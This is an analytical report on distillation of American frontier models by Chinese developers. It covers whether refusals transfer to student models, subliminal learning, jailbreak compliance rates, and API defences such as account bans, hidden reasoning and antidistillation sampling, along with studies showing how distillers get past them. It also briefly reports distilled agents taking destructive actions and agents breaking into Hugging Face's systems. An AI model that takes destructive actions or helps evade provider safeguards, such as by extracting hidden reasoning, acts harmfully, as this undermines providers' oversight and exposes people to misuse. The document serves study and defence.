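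Access to advanced chips may also explain some of Moonshot's progress. Besides accusing the company of distillation, Kratsios alleged that it had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover. The two accusations are in tension, because the more advanced hardware Moonshot had, the less of its progress distillation has to explain.

American critics of distillation are often more certain that it is wrong than they are about how much it helps. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, want sanctions against the companies involved and warn that distillation makes Chinese AI look more independent than it is. Yet they accept that Chinese developers make real advances, and call the amount of skill that distillation transfers "unclear and disputed". One reason is that another model's answers can interact badly with a developer's existing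 training, so the new model doesn't always improve.

The current evidence favors the insiders in this argument. Distillation from Claude probably helped Moonshot, given Anthropic's counts and the source who told Reuters in November that safeguards had slowed the company's work. But it would be the main cause only if it contributed more than a larger model, better architecture and reinforcement learning combined, and no accuser has published anything showing that it did.

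### Attempts to put a number on it

Epoch AI's guess that distillation could save a developer several-fold in computing power is the most useful starting point. AI models tend to improve by similar steps each time computation multiplies by the same factor, so it makes sense to compare the saving $s$ with the shortage $G$ on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{share of the shortage covered} = \frac{\log s}{\log G}$$

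With a tenfold shortage of computing power, a twofold saving covers 30% of the gap, a threefold saving 48% and a fivefold saving 70%. To cover more than half, distillation would have to cut the computing power a developer needs by a factor of more than $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A "several-fold" saving could be above or below that threshold. The calculation also assumes that computing power is the only obstacle.

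*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tries to measure one model's influence on another by examining the text they write. It scores how closely a model's answers resemble those of a reference model and whether the model contradicts itself about its own identity. A high score may point to distillation, but it is open to the same doubts as other comparisons of how models write. Even a perfect measure of resemblance would not show how many months distillation saved the developer.

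General benchmarks have a similar limitation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's general index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to nine by November 2025. The later comparison of Fable 5 with K3 puts it at five (163 to 158). According to the American agencies, Chinese companies were distilling throughout 2025, so distillation did not prevent the gap from tripling that year, though it may have kept the gap from growing even more. SCSP cautions that convergence doesn't establish causation.

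### An illustration with the UK estimates

AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven in mid-2026. The midpoint fell by 2.5 months, from 8 to 5.5. The calculation below uses assumed inputs to illustrate how much of that drop distillation could explain.

Suppose that without a teacher, the training after pre-training takes an open-weight developer four months. Let $f$ be the fraction of that time that answers from closed models save. Since developers were allegedly distilling in both years, only an increase in the saving can explain why the lag got shorter:

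$$\text{share} = \frac{4 \times (f_{2026} - f_{2025})}{2.5}$$

| Assumption | Time saved in 2025 | Time saved in 2026 | Effect on the narrowing | Share of 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally useful in both years (25%, 25%) | 1 month | 1 month | 0 | 0% |
| More useful in 2026 (25%, 50%) | 1 month | 2 months | 1 month | 40% |
| Useful only in 2026 (0%, 50%) | 0 | 2 months | 2 months | 80% |

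In the first row, distillation shortens the lag by the same one month each year, so it explains none of the narrowing. An official could therefore be right that distillation keeps Chinese developers closer to the frontier but wrong that it is why they have caught up. For distillation to explain more than half of the 2.5-month narrowing, the time it saves would have to grow by more than 1.25 months. The campaigns that Anthropic reported grew greatly during 2026, which counts against the first row's assumption of a constant saving, but more exchanges may not save proportionally more time.

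The 2.5-month figure is very uncertain. The lag could have fallen by as much as six months, if it went from the top of the old range to the bottom of the new one, and a one-month effect would then explain only 17% of the fall. It could also have grown by a month, if it went from the bottom of the old range to the top of the new one, in which case there would be no narrowing to explain.

The lag might also have grown beyond eight months if open-weight developers had not improved their methods, because closed models improved quickly in this period. If that alone would have raised the lag to nine months, open-weight developers made up 3.5 months, and the one-month effect in the second row explains 29% of that.

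### A comparison that would separate the causes

A developer could measure the savings, rather than assume them, by extending the test proposed earlier for coding skill. As in that test, one copy of a base model would be fine-tuned on a closed model's answers and another on the base model's own. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning, because any lead the first copy has after fine-tuning may shrink once the second learns from its own attempts.

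Comparing their scores on one day would not be enough to get an answer in months. The developer would have to keep training the copy without a teacher until it reached the other copy's score $s$ on unpublished hacking tasks, including a simulated network. The benefit of distillation is the extra time

$$d(s) = t_{\text{without}}(s) - t_{\text{with}}(s)$$

where each $t$ includes the time spent collecting answers as well as training. If the copy without a teacher never gets there, distillation supplied something that more time could not. A third copy, trained on the answers of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, would show whether the teacher had to be closed at all.

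CyberForge, the nearest experiment, had no reinforcement stage, so it can't show how much of the closed teacher's advantage would have lasted through one. The student's size also matters. In the programming experiments, the larger Nvidia model gained much less from a teacher than the small one, so a result at 31 billion parameters could badly overstate the benefit for K3. Running the comparison at several sizes would at least show whether the benefit grows or shrinks as models get larger.

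Moonshot could run the most informative version of this test itself by removing every example that came from an American model, repeating the stages after pre-training and publishing the difference in results. It would have to reveal what those examples were. Xian's reply implies that K3 was not trained on examples from Fable. If it was not trained on examples from any American model, a full description of the fine-tuning data would be easier to provide and more convincing than another argument about dates.

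## Whether student models inherit a teacher's refusals

Once someone has downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, the only safeguards left are those in the weights. If such a model learned partly from Claude, it might also have learned to refuse what Claude refuses. Anthropic thought this unlikely in February 2026, and by September it was stating without qualification that its safeguards do not transfer to models built by unauthorised distillation. It published no experiment testing this. Other researchers have tested parts of the claim on smaller models. Their results mostly support Anthropic but also show that an open-weight model can lack refusals for reasons unrelated to distillation.

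### How refusals could be lost or kept

A student model can't learn a closed provider's account bans or request filters by imitating the teacher, because the provider enforces them outside the model, on its servers.

A refusal is text, so a student could learn to produce one. But the student's training loss covers only the answers in its training set, and developers have good reason to leave refusals out because they want worked solutions. According to Anthropic, Z.ai switched to models with weaker safeguards when Fable's safeguards thwarted its attempt to collect hacking solutions. Data collected this way consists of cases in which the teacher did the task, so every example shows the student a model agreeing to exploit something.

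Further training can also weaken refusals the student already had, even if the new examples are harmless. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the refusals, and nothing in the new data trains the student to keep refusing.

On the other hand, some refusals may get past the developer's filters into the training data, and the developer can also give the student separate safety training. Even the teacher's harmless answers may carry traces of its general disposition, which the student could pick up.

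### R1 and its students

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and its six students on 310 plainly harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 from WildJailbreak that use adversarial wording to get past refusals. A classifier judged the answers, and on a sample it had agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

| Model | Starting model | Safe answers, StrongReject (%) | Safe answers, WildJailbreak (%) |
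|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.3 | 67.2 |

The students were much less safe than R1 on the plain requests, but this doesn't show that R1's refusals failed to transfer, because the students were never trained on answers from the finished R1. An earlier version wrote their reasoning examples, and DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmlessness only afterward, at the very end of its training. Five of the six students also started from base models without safety training, so they had few refusals for distillation to remove.

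Only the 70B student started from a safety-trained chat model. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the original Llama on 350 requests, and GPT-4o rated Llama's answer safer in 45.7% of cases, more often than it did the student's. In the same tests, QwQ-32B-Preview, the teacher in the Sky-T1 project, answered 97.1% of the StrongReject requests safely, while a later version of Sky-T1 answered 51.4% safely. Both models started from the same Qwen chat model. Jiang and colleagues did not test that chat model, so Sky-T1 may have lost refusals that the chat model had, or QwQ may have gained refusals that Sky-T1 did not pick up.

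*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of hacking requests. It compares R1's 70B student with Llama 3.3, and R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Test | Llama 3.3 | R1's 70B student | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | OpenAI o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General policy violations | 52.9 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
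| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama on all four tests. Llama already helped with nearly three quarters of the cyberattack requests and almost always complied with phishing requests, so there was little room for the student to do worse on those two tests. The large drop in safety was on the test of code interpreter misuse.

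R1 was also almost 33 points less safe than V3 on that test, although it learned to reason mainly through its own reinforcement learning. Training a model to write long reasoning may therefore weaken its refusals in security tasks whether or not a stronger model supplies the examples. Zhou and colleagues noticed that R1 and its student usually refused only if their reasoning trace included a check of whether the request was safe. Traces about maths and programming problems rarely include such a check, so they give a student few examples to learn from.

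Some refusals evidently remained in the weights. When Jiang and colleagues made the R1 models answer without reasoning first, their answers became safer.

Other kinds of caution changed in different directions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models leaked private information in 5.1% of cases in one set-up, compared with 22.4% for ordinary chat models, but produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts.

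### The effect of fine-tuning itself

Showing that distillation causes lost refusals requires a comparison with the same amount of training without a teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small chat models with safety training and distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using a public set of harmless instructions. They also fine-tuned copies of the small models on the set's reference answers. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on the benchmark where distillation did the most damage.

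| Student | Benchmark | Before (%) | After distillation (%) | After fine-tuning on reference answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Training Gemma and Qwen on the reference answers weakened their refusals as much as training them on the teacher's answers. Llama's refusals weakened more with the teacher's answers. The damage also depended heavily on the format of the training examples. With a different format, Gemma's rate after distillation was only 19.2%. Much of the apparent failure to inherit refusals is therefore a side effect of fine-tuning, which a careful developer can reduce.

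Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, report a more dramatic result that is harder to interpret. They trained a Llama model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron, a medical model, and tested it on 50 harmful medical prompts. Its rate of unsafe replies rose from 46% before training to 86% after. But Meditron itself gave unsafe replies to 66% of the prompts, so it had few refusals to pass on, and Jahan and Sun did not train another copy of Llama on medical answers from a different source for comparison.

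In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the training data does include refusals. They collected replies from a closed teacher model, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, and trained three open-weight models using only the text of those replies. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time.

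| Student | Unsafe answers before (%) | After training on all replies (%) | After training on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on all of o1-mini's replies made Gemma and Qwen less safe and left Llama about the same, with a small rise that was within the variation between runs. About a third of the replies were long, careful discussions that engaged with the subject but stayed harmless. The students may have learned to engage without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models on only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training.

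A developer can therefore copy some of a closed model's refusals through an ordinary API, if it wants to and chooses the examples well. The students lost some skill in the process. Llama's score on school maths problems fell from 70.4% to 61.5% with the simple refusals, a drop that might put off a developer competing on benchmarks. *SafeSteer* (2026) shows that a student need not end up refusing everything. Its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students learned safer behaviour from it without refusing harmless requests themselves.

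### Subliminal learning

Refusals might also pass to a student through answers that have nothing to do with safety. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for this kind of transfer. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's team told a teacher model, for example, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before.

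The effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start from weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$. On any input $x$, that change shifts the teacher's output by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how the output responds to each weight. If the student trains to match this output by squared error, its first step is $\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta$, with $\eta$ the learning rate. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

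$$\Delta^\top \big(\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small training step. If the student has a different base model, its weights affect its output differently, so the two matrices don't match and the guarantee no longer holds.

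König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this kind of transfer for refusals. They compared students of a normal teacher with students of a copy whose refusals they had weakened. Both teachers answered the same harmless prompts, and each student started from the same model as its teacher. The share of the weakness that passed on is

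$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of weakened teacher} - \text{student of normal teacher}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{normal teacher}}$$

where each term is the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. For Qwen2.5 with the weakest refusals, this was $(60-6)/(92-4) \approx 0.61$. For Llama 2, almost nothing passed on until the teacher's refusals had nearly collapsed, and then the share was 0.25 to 0.32.

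These experiments show that weak refusals can spread through harmless data. Claude's students could inherit its refusals this way only if strong refusals spread too, which König and colleagues did not test. Those students also don't share a base model with Claude, since Anthropic has never released Claude's weights. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, the effect appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights, and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standing instructions used in training. König and colleagues also used a form of LoRA, so their ratios may not hold for a developer that trains the whole model.

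Traits can nevertheless cross between model families when the data is richer than lists of numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model, one to accept risks of harm to people and the other to avoid them. Both copies then answered the same science questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. Granite, a student model from another family, avoided harm in 52% of test scenarios after training on the cautious teacher's answers and in 28% after training on the other teacher's. Much of this gap came from about 2% of the tokens in the answers, and leaving them out of training cut it from 23.5 points to 9.5.

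The students showed no consistent difference in how often they refused harmful requests. Their two teachers also refused at almost the same rate, complying with 5.5% and 5.0% of HarmBench requests, so there was hardly any difference for the students to inherit. Tang and Yen take the students' result as a sign that imprinting affects the targeted attitude more reliably than safety behaviour in general, but a proper test would need teachers that refuse at different rates.

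In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether students inherit an artificial refusal behaviour. They trained teachers to refuse prompts containing certain trigger words, which the teachers did at least 99% of the time. They then trained students on material without examples of this behaviour. Students that learned from the teacher's text refused triggered prompts at most 3% of the time, while those that learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary instructions refused them 19% to 85.5% of the time.

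The same text did transfer some ability. Students of teachers trained instead on a science test gained almost five points on that test, even though they saw only the teachers' answers to unrelated instructions. Distillation through an API also relies on text alone, so this result fits Anthropic's claim that skill transfers while safeguards don't. However, real refusals occur in response to a broad class of requests rather than a few words, and may affect ordinary answers more than a hidden trigger does.

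In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models distilled from an unsafe agent became more likely to take destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, but they mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions. A student can evidently pick up a teacher's general inclination without adopting the teacher's firm rules or losing its own.

### Refusals in released models

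SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* takes these results from a TechCrunch report and does not give the number of tasks.

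Government tests broadly agree about hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, though perhaps more than in SaferAI's test, where they blocked none. However, GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick into unsafe behaviour than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. AISI mentions refusals only by DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally declined narrow hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but too inconsistently to interfere with the tests.

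DeepSeek's updated R1, an earlier model, could refuse requests but was easy to manipulate. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, it complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI's test measured how well refusals withstand jailbreaking, while SaferAI asked whether a model refuses at all.

Weak refusals are poor evidence of distillation. Moonshot's models had them before the date the American agencies give for the start of its distillation campaign, and closed models have them too. Jiang and colleagues tested Kimi k1.5 in early 2025 and got safe answers to 76.4% of the plain requests but only 46.4% of the adversarial ones. Google's closed Gemini model gave safe answers to 53.2% of the adversarial requests. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways past the refusals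 of newer models from Google and xAI.

### Distillation, the developer's choice and removal by users

An open-weight model that learned from Claude may help with a cyberattack because distillation didn't pass on Claude's refusals, because its developer added none, or because a user removed them. Anthropic's claim is only about the first cause.

Anthropic is probably right that a developer who collects Claude's coding answers as text and trains a different base model on them shouldn't expect to get Claude's refusals as well. But "do not transfer" is too strong as a general rule, because two of the three students of o1-mini became safer after training on simple refusals. Anthropic's description in February of protections being "stripped out" is also slightly misleading, since the student usually never had them.

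Whether the developer adds safety training after fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did with R1, probably matters more. Jiang and colleagues built a set of safe reasoning examples, and two R1 students trained on it became safer and kept their maths and coding scores. Safety training therefore needn't make a model much less capable, but The Next Web found that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

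Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards, and gave selected security partners earlier access. It had also trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes these guardrails as temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. If Anthropic's allegation is true, Z.ai both collected another model's hacking solutions and trained its own model to reject malicious tasks, so a developer that distils another model can still release one that refuses such tasks.

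Some developers may also leave refusals out because defenders find them a nuisance. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. A model that refused every request involving an exploit would have been less useful in that defense.

Users can often remove refusals from an open-weight model, however it was trained. Refusals inherited from Claude would still stop some careless or unskilled users, as well as anyone using the model through a service that kept the refusals in place. They would do little against a capable attacker.

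The loss of refusals is a weak argument against distillation in particular, because a model that reached the same skill without a teacher would also lack Claude's safeguards. Distillation makes the problem worse mainly if it lets models reach that skill sooner.

The difference in refusals changes what the cyber lag means for an attacker. AISI counts the lag from the day a closed model reaches a level of skill, but an attacker can't use that skill if the model refuses to help. Such an attacker may first get real access to it when an open-weight model with the same skill is released. Defenders have the months in between to prepare only as long as the closed model's safeguards hold.

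## Whether API restrictions slow the transfer

A student model trained on a closed model's text rarely picks up the teacher's refusals, so a provider that wants to keep hacking skill from spreading has to limit what developers can collect before training. OpenAI and Anthropic added several such limits during 2026. In laboratory tests, researchers got around most of the limits they tried. Yet by November, people familiar with two Chinese companies said the new safeguards were slowing the companies' work.

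### Keeping out unauthorised customers

Identity and region checks work by denying a developer an account. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent customers exploited most. It can also require customers to prove their identity if their accounts show signs of resale or of use from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail. Honest users lose time and privacy to these checks. Students, independent security researchers and founders of new companies are probably hit hardest, because they have the least paperwork to show. Ordinary programmers in China lose access altogether.

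These checks make accounts more expensive, but proxy resellers can still get them with stolen cards, false identities and other companies' credentials. Resellers can also spread requests across so many accounts that per-account limits would catch little. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or between five and six per account per day. Alibaba used each account more heavily, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

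Providers therefore look for accounts that behave alike. Signs include shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. Finding a whole group at once stops the developer from querying the model at scale, though not always for long. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes from published reports that this kind of detection probably still works only after the fact.

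Detectors can harm honest users by wrongly flagging their accounts. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distillation campaign, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 from campaigns and 999 from honest users. A provider can reduce the harm by waiting for more evidence before it bans anyone, but the campaign continues in the meantime. Anthropic says it blocks requests when it is confident, but gives no error rate.

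Sharing data between labs makes it harder for a banned customer to start again elsewhere. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. One finding can expose several companies. For example, some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. But one provider's mistake could also close an honest customer's accounts at several providers. The White House has promised to share information and help the companies coordinate, but a commentary in Lawfare described the specific commitments as unimpressive.

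### Hiding the reasoning

When providers hide or summarise reasoning traces, developers who train other models on the outputs still get the answers but not the full reasoning, which is the most instructive part. Ordinary customers can no longer check in detail how the model reached its conclusion. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning, because attackers use such changes to make the model reveal that reasoning. This also limits developers who edit conversation histories for ordinary reasons.

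Blocking individual attempts to extract a model's reasoning is not enough. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Even a filter that stopped 99.9% of the techniques would have let about 12 through.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) helps show how much a student model loses without the teacher's reasoning. It tested nine versions of three kinds of defence, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter one as the student, which learned from 10,000 answers. The table gives scores in per cent for the undefended case and four of the defences. The last two columns score the teacher's answers after the defence has altered them, as an honest customer would receive them.

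| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Teacher's answers, maths | Teacher's answers, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Worked steps removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 91.5 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 | 98.8 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 | 97.6 |

Removing the worked steps was the only defence that lowered the student's performance much, and it made the answers customers received worse by an even larger margin. The loss to customers is odd, because the teacher had already worked through each problem before the filter removed the steps, and its final answers should have been as accurate as before. The filter may have cut off or garbled many of those answers. If so, the student learned partly from broken examples, and the defence looks stronger than it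 is. Commercial providers hide a separate reasoning trace and leave the answer intact, so their customers lose far less than the 12.6% suggests.

None of the defences reduced the student's coding ability much. Jiang's explanation is that a program contains its own solution, so a student can learn from the code alone. The same should apply to a working exploit or repair. However, the test consisted of short functions, and the reasoning behind a long attack may not be visible in the finished code.

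Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt approximate reasoning traces from the summaries and answers returned by two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them. They then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a real developer probably would. The model did about as well in maths as one trained on the full hidden traces.

Reinforcement learning can close such gaps because it needs only occasional successes. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

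$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With 16 attempts, the group size DeepSeek used, the chance that at least one succeeds is 15% when $p$, the chance of success on a single attempt, is 1%, and 56% when $p$ is 5%. Even a poor copy of the teacher's reasoning may raise $p$ from 1% to 5%, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more frequent. In the same experiments, distillation raised the chance of success over many attempts more than reinforcement learning did, while reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single attempt more. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy.

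Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, the reverse of DeepSeek's result at 32 billion parameters. The difference may be due to the teachers, which had at most 14 billion parameters in their study and 671 billion in DeepSeek's.

### Antidistillation sampling

Paraphrasing and random errors fail partly because they aren't chosen for their effect on what a student learns. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately changing which tokens the teacher writes, aiming to keep the text useful to a reader while making it harmful to train on.

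The provider doesn't know what student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on a task the provider wants to protect, with a higher loss meaning worse performance. Training the proxy on a token $x$ would move its weights by a small step of size $\eta$, and the harm done by that token is the resulting change in loss:

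$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

All the probabilities here depend on the text so far. If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, a student like the proxy would get worse at the task by learning to write $x$. The teacher then samples its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p(x;\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

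where $\theta_T$ are the teacher's weights, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary sampling. Suppose the teacher would normally choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, at a temperature of 1. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. The teacher now usually writes the more harmful token, which it already considered quite plausible.

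Calculating $\Delta$ directly would be hopelessly slow, because every token in the vocabulary would need its own training step and its own evaluation on the task. Savani and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. For small steps, $\Delta(x)/\eta$ approaches the inner product of two gradients, which can also be calculated by moving the proxy in the direction that makes it worse:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}, \qquad g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$$

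The provider calculates $g$ once and keeps two copies of the proxy, one normal and one slightly worse at the task. A token is harmful if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the normal copy does. For each new token generated, one run of each copy is enough to check the whole vocabulary.

In the experiments, the teacher was a 7B model distilled from R1, the proxy was a 3B Qwen model and the student was a 3B Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the teacher could still get about 70% right while producing traces that left the student worse than if it had not been trained on them. Raising the temperature enough to have the same effect on the student would have reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The method therefore worked even though the student came from a different model family than the proxy.

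The published examples also show what a customer would have to read. At 82% accuracy, a trace about saving up for a wallet is nearly normal, with a stray phrase. At about 71%, another trace opens with the word "fiber" repeated many times and an irrelevant remark about software, then reaches the right answer. At 28%, most of the text is nonsense.

### Tests against a more determined student

Savani and colleagues assumed that the distiller asks each question once and trains on the answer as it arrives. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same models but a distiller who makes a little more effort. They tested only settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. At every one, cleaning obvious damage out of the text before training was enough to raise the student above its undistilled level.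 When the distiller sent at least twice as many requests as there were questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings.

A provider can't easily forbid the extra requests, because the defence makes the teacher wrong more often and honest customers also ask again. A distiller needs few more attempts than they do. When Libon and colleagues added one input option that some APIs offer, the student recovered almost fully at every setting they tested. Anthropic has removed that option from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models, so the result doesn't apply directly to them, but it does show that an API's other features can determine whether such a defence works.

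Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They then added reinforcement learning after the distillation. All three strengths made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings nearly matched one trained on normal traces and did better than a model that had never been distilled. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, but it left the teacher of little use. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial provider, because its customers could move to a competitor.

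*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a newer defence that disturbs the style and structure of the reasoning traces. The paper reports that student models still did badly on GSM8K when trained on traces reworded by an older paraphrasing program. The defence withstood rewording better than many hidden patterns in text do, but rewording is a weaker test than the further training that defeated antidistillation sampling.

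All these experiments used small student models, and those on antidistillation sampling covered only maths. A provider that wanted to stop others from distilling its model's hacking skill would have to measure the proxy's loss on security tasks. It would then alter the code and commands that its customers run, where a small change can stop a program from working. Altered outputs therefore look like a poor way to lengthen the cyber lag until someone shows that their effect on students survives reinforcement learning and that they don't make the product worse for customers.

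### The delays of November 2026

The laboratory results suggest that a capable developer can overcome the defences on individual answers, but they do not account for bans, identity checks or the staff time spent getting around them. The best evidence on the combined effect is the Reuters report of 26 November, which described Moonshot's switch to other teacher models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) is a fuller version of that report and also covers Z.ai.

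Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. That person also said Z.ai had hoped to finish and release the model by the end of the year, but new American limits on overseas computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

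These dates give a rough upper limit on the delay the safeguards caused. A slip from November to the end of December is at most two months, and the safeguards caused only part of it. If they caused half of a one-month slip, they delayed Z.ai by about two weeks, compared with the cyber lag of four to seven months that AISI measured. They may also have made the model worse, which can't be judged from a release date. The much longer delays in the report come from losing computing power. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, whatever happens to distillation.

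The new chip rule is a poor explanation for the missed date. It took effect on 19 November, and GLM-5.5, a 3-trillion-parameter model due that month, should have finished most of its training by then, though data centres may have begun turning Chinese customers away earlier. The model's size is a more likely rival explanation. GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter model underneath GLM-5.4, and ordinary engineering problems could easily delay such a project by weeks.

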